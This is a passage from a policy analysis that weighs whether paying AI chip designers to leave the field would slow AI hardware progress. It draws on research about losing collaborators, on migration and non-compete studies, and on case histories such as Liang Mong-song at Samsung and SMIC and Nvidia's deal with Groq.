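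The average result describes what happens when a typical inventor loses a typical partner, and was not driven by the loss of unusually brilliant colleagues. Studies of other groups have found losses of a similar size. Jaravel and colleagues cite falls in output of 8% among people who lost a star life scientist as a collaborator and 16% among those who lost a star immunologist. After the Nazi dismissals, losing an average co-author reduced a scientist's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

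The survivors could look for new partners, but inventors tend to keep working with people they know. In the comparison group, collaborators added after the matched inventor's nominal date of death accounted for only a quarter of later patents. Partnerships can also continue after inventors change jobs. Jaravel and colleagues looked at teams that applied for a patent in 2002. When a member applied for another patent between 1997 and 2007, at least one teammate was also on it 30% of the time. The figure was still 22% when a different company owned the patent.

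A team that changes employer together can keep much of what makes it productive. Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose companies went bankrupt in *Teams and Bankruptcy*. Inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. However, people who had worked together were likely to move to the same new company, and those who did became more productive. A government trying to slow one rival should therefore worry much more about a whole team moving to that rival than about the same number of people who have not worked together.

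### Newcomers after a star's death

The evidence so far suggests that losing designers would do more harm than their number alone would lead one to expect, but a field can also attract new people. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied areas of the life sciences in which an eminent researcher had died early. After the death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while other researchers published more.

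Their sample contained 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They came from an elite of about 13,000, roughly the top 5% of American academic life scientists, chosen mainly for their funding, citations, patents and honours. To define each star's subfields, the researchers took the papers the star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. Software then used the words and subject keywords in those papers to find others on the same topic, ignoring who had written or cited them. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields.

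For example, one subfield of the geneticist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, came from a 1998 paper in *Science* about how yeast forms spores. The software found 72 articles related to that paper. The comparison subfields came from ten other papers that living stars published in *Science* that year, including one on how the hepatitis C virus behaves in patients. The full comparison group contained 31,142 subfields.

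After a star's death, collaborators' publications in the subfield fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and other scientists' publications rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, although that estimate is imprecise and the true change may have been zero. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed a similar pattern. Both the fall and the rise grew over time, and the rise fully offset the fall within five years.

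The extra papers came mostly from outsiders rather than from the star's established competitors. Few of these newcomers were beginners. They had been working on other subjects, brought in more recent ideas, and rarely built on the star's own papers. Their papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. The stars do not seem to have blocked them deliberately, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal.

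Science as a whole still lost what the star would have produced, even though publication in the star's subfields recovered. The publication counts leave out the star's own papers, so the recovery happened among other researchers. The newcomers did not publish more overall, but wrote more papers in the star's subfields and fewer elsewhere.

This shift between fields is a serious problem for a programme intended to slow AI chips. Suppose the programme paid 1,000 accelerator designers to leave chip design, and companies replaced them with engineers who had been designing phone and network chips. The world would have 1,000 fewer chip designers, but most of the delay might be to phones and network equipment. The programme would work better if it also covered the engineers most likely to be hired as replacements, but it would then cost much more and slow products that nobody considers dangerous.

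### When one country's loss is another's gain

Many of the scientists dismissed in Germany continued their careers abroad. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* that after dismissed chemists arrived in the United States, patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' research fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists.

That comparison group helps to rule out the possibility that American companies were catching up in all the specialities of German chemists, who led the world in the early twentieth century. The study covered 166 classes of US patents in which academic chemists from Germany or Austria had been active, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. If American companies had been catching up across the board, patenting should have risen just as fast in the classes where the chemists had stayed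 in Germany.

The émigrés might still have chosen fields that were already about to take off in America. To check this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody knew who would have to leave, as an instrumental variable. This method uses only the part of the pattern that the dismissals explain, and it again showed a substantial increase in patenting. American patenting in these fields remained high into the 1950s, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

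Most of the increase came from new researchers entering the émigrés' fields, rather than from Americans already there becoming more productive. In the study of star deaths, by contrast, newcomers arrived after a prominent scientist had gone. The difference may be that the life scientists dominated well-developed fields, whereas the chemists brought knowledge that was scarce in their new country. If so, an experienced accelerator architect would be worth more to a country with few of them than to Silicon Valley, and stopping her from moving there would hold that country back more than paying her to retire would slow the world.

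The German loss and the American gain can't be added up to find the effect on world science, because the loss is measured in standard deviations of scientific output and the gain is a percentage change in patents. The two studies do show that an expulsion can weaken one country for a long time while strengthening another. A badly designed diversion programme could have a similar result if engineers accepted payouts to leave American chip design and then took AI hardware jobs in Shenzhen.

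### Laws that keep people where they are

Governments can also affect where researchers work by changing employment or immigration law. A non-compete is a contract term that bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set time. American states differ in whether their courts enforce non-competes, and changes in state law have created several natural experiments.

Michigan had long banned the enforcement of non-competes, but in 1985 it repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a wider antitrust reform. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to track inventors' job changes, and compared Michigan with other states that still did not enforce non-competes. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers. The effect was stronger for inventors with skills specific to their company and for those who specialised in a narrow technical field, and many chip designers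 fit both descriptions.

Although the change in the law helped companies keep their staff, it also led some inventors to leave Michigan. Marx, Singh and Fleming found that it increased movement to states that did not enforce non-competes, and that the most productive and best-connected inventors were especially likely to go. A national law would be harder to escape, except for engineers willing to emigrate.

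In theory, non-competes could speed up innovation or slow it down. A company may invest more in research and training if its engineers can't take the results to a rival, but knowledge spreads more slowly when people stay put, and new companies are harder to start. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei studied changes in enforceability across American states over more than two decades and found that stricter enforcement reduced patenting. They argue that the fall reflects a real loss of innovation rather than companies keeping more inventions secret once their staff could not leave.

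This makes non-competes a strange tool for slowing AI hardware. They keep designers working on chips, though they may slow the field a little by keeping ideas inside companies. They would also protect Nvidia from start-ups that its engineers might otherwise found. They are of little use in California, where much of the industry is, because the state refuses to enforce most of them.

Immigration restrictions have a different weakness, because employers can move the job instead of the worker. American companies use H-1B visas to hire skilled foreigners, and the government limits how many it issues each year. Glennon studied how multinational companies responded when these visas became scarcer in the 2000s, comparing those that relied on them heavily with those that did not. The heavy users hired more people at their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, India and China.

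Chip companies could do the same, since they already have design offices in several countries. If a payout scheme covered only designers in the United States, Nvidia could hire replacements in India or Israel. The scheme would then move AI hardware work abroad without reducing it much.

### The results side by side

The table gives each event and its main effect. The percentages are not directly comparable, because some describe individual inventors and others describe whole fields.

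| Study | Event | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldinger | Departments lose 10% of their human capital | Departments with smaller losses | Output falls by 0.2 standard deviations and does not recover |
| Waldinger | Departments lose 10% of their physical capital | Departments with less damage | Output falls by 0.05 standard deviations, then recovers |
| Jaravel and colleagues | 4,714 inventors die aged 60 or younger | Co-inventors of similar people who lived | Survivors' citation-weighted patents are 15% lower after eight years |
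| Azoulay and colleagues | 452 star life scientists die | Subfields of living stars | Collaborators publish 20.7% less and others 8.6% more |
| Moser and colleagues | German Jewish chemists reach the United States | Fields of other German chemists | US patenting rises by 31% |
| Marx, Strumsky and Fleming | Michigan starts enforcing non-competes | States that do not enforce them | Inventors change employers less often |
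| Marx, Singh and Fleming | Michigan starts enforcing non-competes | States with no such change | More inventors leave for states without enforcement |
| Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei | States change how strictly they enforce non-competes | States with no change | Stricter enforcement reduces patenting |
| Glennon | H-1B visas become scarcer | Companies that rely on them less | Companies hire more people abroad |

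### Would a large chip team recover?

The study of co-inventors is the closest match to chip design, because many of its subjects worked in industry and the effect appeared in every broad category of technology. It also gives a rough way to adjust the earlier estimate that a 20% slowdown lasting three years would delay growth in computing power by 3.1 months.

Suppose 1,000 designers work in 200 teams of five, and one person leaves each team. If each of the 800 who remain becomes 9% less productive, they do the work of 728 people. The loss is then 27% rather than 20%, and the delay grows from 3.1 months to about 4.2. If the companies immediately replace all 200 leavers with equally good engineers, the teams still have to learn to work together, so they do the work of 928 people. The loss is then 7%, and the delay is about 1.1 months.

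If 40 complete teams leave instead, nobody who remains has lost a close partner, so the loss is exactly 20%. A company that hires 40 established teams to replace them may lose almost nothing. For a given number of payouts, a programme would therefore do more damage by taking one person from each team, unless a complete team had skills that nobody else had.

These figures are rough. The 9% average covers many years and probably overstates the effect in the first three years, because the losses build up slowly. But it may understate the effect on chip teams, whose members may work together every day for years. The study's co-inventors included people who had shared only one patent, and closer partnerships suffered bigger losses. Patents are also an imperfect measure of engineering work, since a verification engineer who finds a disastrous mistake before tape-out may never be named on one.

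Chip companies differ most from the subjects of these studies in rehiring. AI companies pay extraordinary amounts for people they consider exceptional. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier (2026) and his co-author Nathan Sanders note that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years. Technology companies have also spent billions on "reverse-acquihires", in which they hire a start-up's leading staff without buying the start-up. Schneier and Sanders think this spending is a mistake, because teams rather than lone geniuses produce the most important advances. But hiring several leading people from the same start-up may be a sensible way to get a team that already works well together.

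Money helps a single company replace lost designers much more than it helps the whole industry. If Nvidia loses 200 designers and hires 200 from AMD, Nvidia recovers but AMD is 200 short. When one inventor dies, the employer can look for a substitute in an otherwise unchanged labour market. If a fifth of all accelerator designers left in the same year, every company would be looking for replacements at once. The German dismissals are a better guide to losses on that scale than the deaths of individual inventors, although chip companies could still recruit from related fields.

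It isn't clear that outsiders could take over as easily in chips as they did in the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues warn that where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for using it probably favour insiders. They looked for this in subfields that depend on large clinical trials and found effects about the same size as elsewhere, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. They also leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research, where companies choose problems based on market demand. An outsider with a good idea for an accelerator needs costly design software and a place in a factory's production schedule. Google and Amazon can afford both, so the newcomers in this industry may be large companies rather than individual engineers.

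A sudden death gives colleagues no time to prepare, whereas someone who accepts a payout could spend months training a successor and might answer questions afterwards. To slow the work as much as possible, a programme would have to forbid such help, and employers would probably fight that rule. A payout would also appeal most to people who were already thinking of leaving, some of whom would have left anyway, whereas inventors die regardless of how much they enjoy the work.

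## Case histories of chip engineers who changed employer or country

The statistical studies average over many researchers, most of them outside the chip industry. Case histories give more detail about what particular chip engineers knew when they changed jobs and what their new employers then achieved. They are mainly evidence about holding back one rival rather than slowing the whole industry, because nearly all of these engineers kept working on chips after they moved.

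### Japanese engineers and Korean memory

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, holds the data a computer is working on. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) describes how leadership of the memory industry passed from the United States to Japan in the early 1980s and from Japan to Korea in the 1990s. Between 1998 and 2002, three Japanese companies, Fujitsu, Toshiba and Mitsubishi, gave up standard DRAM, and two others, Hitachi and NEC, moved theirs into a joint venture.

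Some Japanese engineers had gone to work for the Korean companies. Fukagawa interviewed several of them for *A study on the Role of Japanese Engineers in Korean Industrial Innovation*, asking how they had helped Korea catch up in both chips and consumer electronics. Such interviews can show what the engineers taught, but not how quickly the Korean companies would have learned it without them.

Samsung seems to have wanted such people partly to teach. In a press account that Industry Analysts reposted, an engineer who expected the Japanese company Ricoh to lay him off interviewed for 90 minutes for a job at Samsung. Most of the questions were about technology he had helped develop, and one of the three interviewers had left a Japanese manufacturer. The job paid better than Ricoh but involved long trips to South Korea and China to give technical guidance. He turned it down because he had elderly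 parents to care for.

His story is also a reason to doubt that the engineers who left caused Japan's decline. Ricoh's profits were falling before Samsung approached him. If other Japanese engineers were in the same position, some of them left because their employers were already doing badly.

Samsung had other sources of expertise. Chin Dae-Je, who led the team behind its 16-megabit DRAM, had spent seven years at IBM. He told the Los Angeles Times (*A New Force in Chip Wars*) that IBM sent him off with encouragement and a two-month bonus because it wanted a strong competitor to break Japan's hold on the memory chip market. Korea was also training its own engineers. According to StatNano (2022), former students of Kim Choong-Ki, a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, began taking top posts across the country's chip industry in the mid-1980s.

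Kwon Oh-hyun, a Samsung veteran, attributes much of the company's lead in memory chips to money. In Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Top Contributor Kwon Oh-hyun*, he says that Samsung's owners invested boldly during downturns, when the salaried managers of Japanese companies could not. Kwon was arguing for owner leadership, so he had a reason to favour this explanation, but a memory company does need enormous investment to take the lead.

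The Japanese advisers probably saved Samsung some time. Samsung could use their advice because it had capable engineers of its own and the money to build factories. Keeping the advisers at home probably would not have preserved Japan's lead.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song is the best-known example of an engineer who seems to have changed which company was ahead. He worked at TSMC for almost 20 years and was one of the main people behind its FinFET process, according to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*. A FinFET is a transistor with a raised fin that leaks less current than a flat transistor at very small sizes. Liang left in 2009, after TSMC passed him over to run all its research and development.

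According to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), Liang taught at Sungkyunkwan University, whose main backer is Samsung, before joining the company itself. His non-compete expired in February 2011, and that July he became a chief technology officer at Samsung. TSMC sued, and in August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year.

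By then Samsung had overtaken TSMC, Liang's old employer. Chip companies name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser chips. Samsung began mass production of its 14-nanometre FinFET chips in early 2015, a few months before TSMC's 16-nanometre process was ready. According to CDRinfo, TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, had told investors in January that the company would lose to Samsung in FinFETs that year. Business Next claims that Liang pushed Samsung ahead "near single-handedly".

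There is good evidence that TSMC's knowledge reached Samsung. The court relied on outside experts who compared the two companies' processes. Samsung's 65-nanometre process differed from TSMC's, but its 45-, 32- and 28-nanometre processes grew more and more similar to TSMC's. The experts listed seven important features that were nearly identical. One part of Samsung's 28-nanometre transistors was diamond-shaped, like TSMC's, whereas IBM's was U-shaped.

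It is harder to establish how much of this was due to Liang. Samsung was already making 45-nanometre processors for Apple's first iPad in 2010, more than a year before he formally joined. Either he was helping Samsung from the university, as TSMC suspected, or some of the resemblance had another cause. Samsung also had a large engineering staff and far more money than most companies trying to catch up. TSMC may also have slowed itself down. DiskMFR's *Liang Mengsong*, an article on a component vendor's website, says TSMC's managers were putting effort into advanced packaging and wanted Liang to work on it. The packaging work later became very profitable.

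Liang's departure may have caused TSMC to lose its lead for a time, but the company still had his former colleagues, its factories and the process he had helped to develop. TSMC is now the main manufacturer of AI chips.

In 2017 Liang joined SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and soon became one of its two chief executives. When he arrived, Lien and Shen expected him to help the company start making FinFETs (*Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*). SMIC began volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019 and was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022. TSMC had reached the equivalent generations in 2015 and 2018, about four years earlier in each case.

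*Darth Vader in Semiconductor Industry?*, a forum post by Chen, says that SMIC stunned the world by making 7-nanometre chips although it could not buy the most advanced manufacturing machines. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process didn't use those machines either, so SMIC was following a route that another company had already found. A DiskMFR article claims that Liang raised the share of working chips from SMIC's 14-nanometre process from 3% to over 95% in 298 days, but it offers no evidence for these figures, and this share normally rises as a new process matures.

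Liang's work at SMIC, unlike his work at Samsung, provides useful evidence about how much an engineer can contribute without current trade secrets. By 2017, he had been away from TSMC for eight years, and what he remembered of its processes was several generations old. He had seen Samsung's 14-nanometre process more recently, but he had left before Samsung made 7-nanometre chips. If he made a large difference to SMIC's 7-nanometre work, it was probably more through judgement and experience, which a non-disclosure agreement can do little to restrict, than through particular secrets.

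### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen.

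The team included recently retired engineers and scientists who were born in China. The Chinese government also recruited Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, whose group at a Shanghai institute filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. Government programmes for chip experts working abroad offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, plus help buying a home.

The team finished the prototype in early 2025. It produces extreme-ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

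ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and nearly two decades passed before customers could buy chips made with its machines. If the Shenzhen team succeeds in 2030, it will have gone from a prototype to working chips in about five years. This comparison overstates the Chinese team's speed, because a few working chips from a prototype fall far short of reliable mass production. The team also started with proof that EUV lithography works commercially, and it could take parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand.

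Reuters' anonymous sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, but the project also had plenty of other help. Huawei coordinated companies and research institutes that employed thousands of engineers. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from lithography machines. Other Chinese groups were also working on the light source. Chinese media cited by Asia Times reported that two teams were pursuing it in parallel.

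The machine's worst weakness is its optics. An EUV machine focuses light with extremely precise mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss, and the Shenzhen researchers have struggled to obtain anything comparable. Recruiting former ASML engineers left a large gap because they presumably know what the mirrors have to do, but it is Zeiss's staff who know how to make them.

ASML has suffered little visible harm so far, since it still has no competitor in EUV. The harm would come if China succeeds and ASML loses future sales of both EUV and older machines.

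### Nvidia and Groq

The case closest to AI chip design is Nvidia's deal with the American start-up Groq. Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's TPU, founded Groq to design chips for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that it had licensed its technology non-exclusively to Nvidia, and that Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia. Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive.

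The number of engineers who moved is in dispute. Two former Groq engineers who owned shares have sued the company's board, alleging that Nvidia hired "almost all" of Groq's engineers, as many as 200 people, according to Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces*, a Romanian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Groq calls the lawsuit baseless. The same article says that $17 billion of the $20 billion price was for the licence and the other $3 billion went into a pool of Nvidia shares for certain engineers who moved. The average was $15 million each if 200 people shared the pool, and higher if fewer did, though Ross and other senior people may have received most of it. Anyone trying to pay a team like this to leave AI hardware would still have faced a very high competing offer.

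Nvidia's accounts suggest that it was paying mainly for future work. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It recorded another $14.4 billion, or 85% of the total, as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of separately identifiable assets. Nvidia attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. Because goodwill is a remainder, it is an imprecise measure of the engineers' value and could also include the benefit to Nvidia of weakening a competitor.

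Nvidia got a product out of the deal quickly. It announced a processor based on Groq's technology in March 2026, and *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reported on 24 August that complete racks of the chips were in full production. Igor Arsovski, formerly Groq's chief architect and now a vice-president at Nvidia, presented the design at the Hot Chips conference that month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), one rack produced 3,431 tokens a second on a medium-sized model, about four times as many as the next-fastest public service. The test favoured Nvidia, because its system handled one request at a time on a private connection while its competitors' systems were serving many customers.

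Eight months is far too short to design and manufacture a new chip from scratch, so the engineers must have done most of the work at Groq. The architecture goes back to a design Groq described in 2020. Nvidia contributed the rest of the system, its sales force and its customers. The quick launch is therefore weak evidence of how productive the engineers have been since they moved.

Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, reports that Groq now plans to install Nvidia's racks, which use the technology Groq invented. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) predicted in a letter to Nvidia that Groq would innovate more slowly. They argued that a licence to Groq's technology would be worth much less to other companies now that the people who could improve it worked for Nvidia. They also cited a report that OpenAI had been discussing Groq's chips until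 the Nvidia deal ended the talks. OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia.

The senators' concern about competition also matters for the pace of AI hardware. If Groq's engineers and Nvidia's own teams would have produced competing lines of inference chips, merging them could slow progress. Nvidia dropped a chip of its own, Rubin CPX, in favour of Groq's. But Groq's design will now reach many more customers, more quickly, than a start-up could have managed. The deal has probably increased the supply of fast inference in the short run, but it could either speed up or slow down progress in the long run.

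### Moves between AI companies' chip teams

AI companies have begun hiring chip designers. OpenAI has developed a chip called Jalapeno with Broadcom and plans to start using it in late 2026. Anthropic is assembling its own design team because it can't get enough processors, according to *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026).

Clive Chan left OpenAI's chip team for Anthropic. He announced the move on 6 June 2026, in a post that Pulse 2.0's *Clive Chan joins Anthropic after helping build custom AI chip program* (2026) reproduces. Chan had been the second person hired for OpenAI's chip programme and had worked there for about 2.4 years. The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs* quotes him as saying of the team he was leaving that he didn't think there was "a better chip design team anywhere".

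In August, Anthropic hired Amir Salek, a much more senior designer. He ran Google's TPU business until 2022 and delivered the first seven generations of the chip, according to *Anthropic taps Google chip veteran Amir Salek* (Bass, 2026). He had also worked at Nvidia. Both men know how to build an AI chip programme inside a company whose main business is something else, which may be as valuable to Anthropic as their knowledge of circuits.

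It is too early to judge the results. Neither hire has yet led to a chip of Anthropic's own, and OpenAI still expects to start using Jalapeno on schedule. Google continued the TPU after losing Ross and later Salek, which suggests that a well-established programme can survive the loss of prominent people. But Google's chips might have been better if they had stayed.

Moves like Chan's, and those of the engineers who went from Groq to Nvidia, leave the total number of AI chip designers unchanged. Salek is a partial exception. He worked for Cerberus Capital Management, a private equity firm, after Google and was effectively out of AI chip work for about four years, so his return probably adds one experienced person to the field. Anyone running a programme that pays designers to leave would have to expect offers like Anthropic's to tempt some of them back, especially when chips are scarce. The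 new teams could also enlarge the field by recruiting engineers who work on phone or network chips.

### Whether the knowledge is in individuals or teams

Liang's record at Samsung and SMIC suggests that one experienced leader can help a new employer a great deal when it already has good engineers and equipment. The common industry view that advanced chipmaking knowledge belongs to teams rather than individuals therefore does not seem strictly true.

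Suppose, for example, that there are ten plausible ways to carry out a difficult manufacturing step, and each takes three months to test. An engineer who has seen eight of them fail can save a new employer up to two years, but the employer still needs a factory and a team that can make one of the remaining two work.

Three cases fit the finding of Jaravel and colleagues that people who have worked together for years are worth more together than apart. TSMC seemed worried about more than Liang's own knowledge, since it also asked the court to stop him from giving Samsung information about TSMC's research staff, which would have helped Samsung recruit them. The Shenzhen project had several former ASML engineers but still lacked Zeiss's expertise. Nvidia reportedly hired nearly all of Groq's engineering team, although its licence already gave it the technology.

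Some knowledge is also in documents. A former Samsung engineer told a Seoul court that the Chinese memory maker CXMT had wanted a confidential Samsung process document from the start, TechSpot reports. Prosecutors say CXMT also recruited engineers, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, so it evidently thought it needed people who could use the document.

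Like the émigré chemists, Liang probably helped his new employers more than he hurt his old one by leaving. TSMC lost his future work but kept its knowledge of how to make FinFETs, while Samsung gained his future work and much of what he had learned at TSMC. A payout that moved him into another industry would have removed only his future work from chipmaking.

### Which moves become famous

These cases are a biased sample that makes the average transfer look more effective than it is. If 50 companies each hired an expert from a competitor and five of them then pulled ahead, journalists would write mostly about those five. The engineers who moved and achieved nothing would remain unknown, and so would many who turned down an offer, as the man from Ricoh did.

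Companies also tend to hire a leading expert when they are about to spend heavily on the expert's technology, so some of the progress that follows would have happened anyway. SMIC hired Liang as it was preparing to make FinFETs, and Anthropic hired Salek as it was starting to build a chip team. The people who describe these events also often have something at stake. TSMC wanted to win its lawsuit, and the former Groq engineers want compensation.

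The most frequently cited cases involve manufacturing. A process like TSMC's has hundreds of steps whose settings affect one another, and competitors can't learn most of those settings by examining a finished chip. AI chip designers may carry fewer secrets of this kind, because companies publish papers about their architectures and many designers use the same commercial software. They also need less equipment to use their knowledge. Ross could start a company to compete with Google's TPU without owning a factory, whereas Liang needed a company that already had one.

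Groq is the only design case here in which the new employer has a product on the way to customers, and the engineers had largely designed that product before they moved. The first inference chip they design from scratch at Nvidia will be a better test, but it could be years away.

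## How well chip design skills transfer, and what can replace them

Unlike most of the engineers in the case histories, people who joined a diversion programme would have to find work outside AI hardware. If their skills are worth little elsewhere, they'll want more money to leave, and more of what they could have contributed will be lost. The programme also depends on how easily companies can replace them, because it isn't worth paying someone to give up a job that a retrained programmer or an AI tool can do as well.

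### Which skills survive a change of job

Economists use the term human capital for the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive. In the 1960s, Gary Becker distinguished general human capital, which is useful to many employers, from specific human capital, which is useful to only one. The ability to write Verilog is fairly general within the chip industry, while knowing which of Nvidia's internal test scripts gives false alarms is specific to Nvidia.

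Much of what a designer knows falls between these extremes, because it is useful in some occupations but not in others. Gathmann and Schönberg studied this middle ground in *How General Is Human Capital?* (2010). They combined the employment records of German workers with surveys of the tasks people do in each occupation, then calculated how similar any two occupations are:

similarity = Σ(aⱼ × bⱼ) ÷ √(Σaⱼ² × Σbⱼ²)

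Here aⱼ is the importance of task j in the first occupation, bⱼ is its importance in the second, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. The similarity is 1 if the two occupations have the same mix of tasks and 0 if they have no tasks in common. The distance between them is 1 minus the similarity.

Suppose a verification engineer spends two hours in ten on logic design, five on testing and three on programming, while an engineer who checks aircraft electronics spends two on logic design, six on testing and two on programming. The similarity between them is 40 ÷ √(38 × 44), or 0.98, so the distance is only 0.02. A developer of trading software who spends no time on logic design, three hours on testing and seven on programming is at a distance of 0.23 from the verification engineer.

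Gathmann and Schönberg found that workers tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and that this tendency grows with experience. Skills were more portable than earlier research had suggested, and those that transferred between similar occupations explained up to about half of workers' wage growth. A senior designer therefore probably has more to lose than a recent graduate from moving to an occupation with very different tasks.

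Researchers can do the same calculation for American jobs with O\*NET, a database funded by the US Department of Labor that rates the skills, knowledge and activities each occupation needs. But O\*NET has a single category for computer hardware engineers, so it can't show whether a verification engineer has better options than a physical designer. The formula also gives the same distance between two jobs in either direction, although an architect could probably learn to write tests sooner than a test writer could learn architecture.

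### Where each speciality could go

The table gives rough judgements about which moves would use or waste each kind of engineer's skills, based on the work they do. The last column lists the main moves out of AI chip design that would still speed up AI hardware.

| Speciality | Keeps most of its value in | Loses much of its value in | Still helps AI hardware in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Automotive, telecoms and aerospace processors | Medical devices with simple chips, ordinary software | Self-driving chips, data-centre networking |
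| Verification | Aerospace, automotive, medical devices | Routine business software | EDA companies |
| Analogue | Medical sensors, radar, radio equipment | Finance, software | Fast links between AI chips |
| Physical design | Advanced telecoms and automotive chips | Finance, software, chips made on old processes | EDA companies, data-centre networking |
| Low-level software | Finance, embedded systems, most other software | Few places | AI companies, AI compilers |

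An accelerator architect knows how to keep thousands of arithmetic units supplied with data. A carmaker would value that skill for driver-assistance chips, but those chips are themselves AI accelerators, and the ideas in them could be reused in data centres. Telecoms has the same problem. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 network chip can carry 102.4 terabits a second and was designed for AI clusters with more than a million accelerators, according to the company's *Corporate Responsibility Report*. A programme that counted all networking as safe could end up paying people to build bigger AI clusters.

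Verification engineers have the best range of harmless jobs to move to. Aircraft and medical device makers have to show regulators that their electronics are safe, which takes the same patience and many of the same methods as checking chip designs. The engineers would need to learn new safety standards, but that might take months rather than years. Trading firms also hire a few of them to work on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure, because a faster circuit can help a firm win a trade. Those jobs pay well, but there are too few for thousands of people.

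Analogue designers work with continuously varying voltages rather than ones and zeros. AI chips need analogue circuits for clocks, power control and the fast links that carry data between chips. Chen and colleagues describe analogue and radio-frequency design as still heavily manual, whereas digital designers have mature software. Analogue engineers are therefore hard to replace, and they would also be useful for work on ultrasound machines, hearing aids and radar. If a payout programme could recruit only a few hundred people, analogue engineers would be good candidates, especially those who design the fast links.

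Physical designers lose more when they leave the most advanced chips. An engineer who has spent years meeting the thousands of layout rules of a 3-nanometre process would have no use for much of that knowledge on a simple implant chip. A job on phone processors would use more of it, but would also leave the engineer one job change away from accelerators.

Low-level software engineers write the drivers, compilers and small, fast programs that let AI models use a chip well. They can work almost anywhere, and AI companies are among the most eager to hire them. A program that uses an existing chip 20% more efficiently gives the chip's owner as much extra computing power as a 20% faster chip would, so moving these engineers from Nvidia to an AI company would not slow the growth of AI computing power.

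A payout contract would have to define the work a person gives up, rather than the industry. It would also have to cover some jobs that don't look like AI work, because a verification engineer who joins an EDA company could speed up every accelerator team that buys its tools, and one who becomes a professor would train successors. The moves that preserve the most skill tend to be closest to AI hardware, but aerospace and medical devices are a reasonable compromise for verification and analogue engineers.

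### What is known about actual moves

Intel cut its core workforce by about 15% in 2025. Data on where its design engineers went next, broken down by speciality, would help show what chip engineers do when they have to leave, but nobody seems to have published any. Company-wide totals are not much help because they mix designers with factory technicians, managers and office staff.

There was certainly demand for them at other chip companies. Nvidia hired 6,000 people in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in January, according to NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026*. AMD says its workforce is roughly 2.5 times larger than in 2020, although acquisitions account for some of that growth. A chip engineer who lost a job at Intel could therefore have moved into AI hardware, the opposite of what diversion is meant to achieve. Layoffs are also an imperfect guide to how payouts would work,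 because the employer chooses who leaves.

There is better evidence on how much money it takes to make researchers change direction. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health set money aside for proposals on particular topics. He compared who applied with how close their earlier work was to the topic and how much money was available. Scientists were less likely to apply for topics further from their own. Myers concluded that the costs of switching are large, because it took substantial extra funding to attract scientists who would have to change direction even slightly.

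Myers's estimate can't be converted into the cost of moving a chip designer. Scientists can't spend a research grant on themselves, so a dollar of personal income should be more persuasive. But the scientists in the study stayed in biomedicine and kept their laboratories, while a designer who moves into medical devices changes employer, product and colleagues. Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A programme to slow AI chip development would also benefit from attracting the most productive designers, but their employers would fight hardest to keep them.

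### What designers earn, and how rarely they leave

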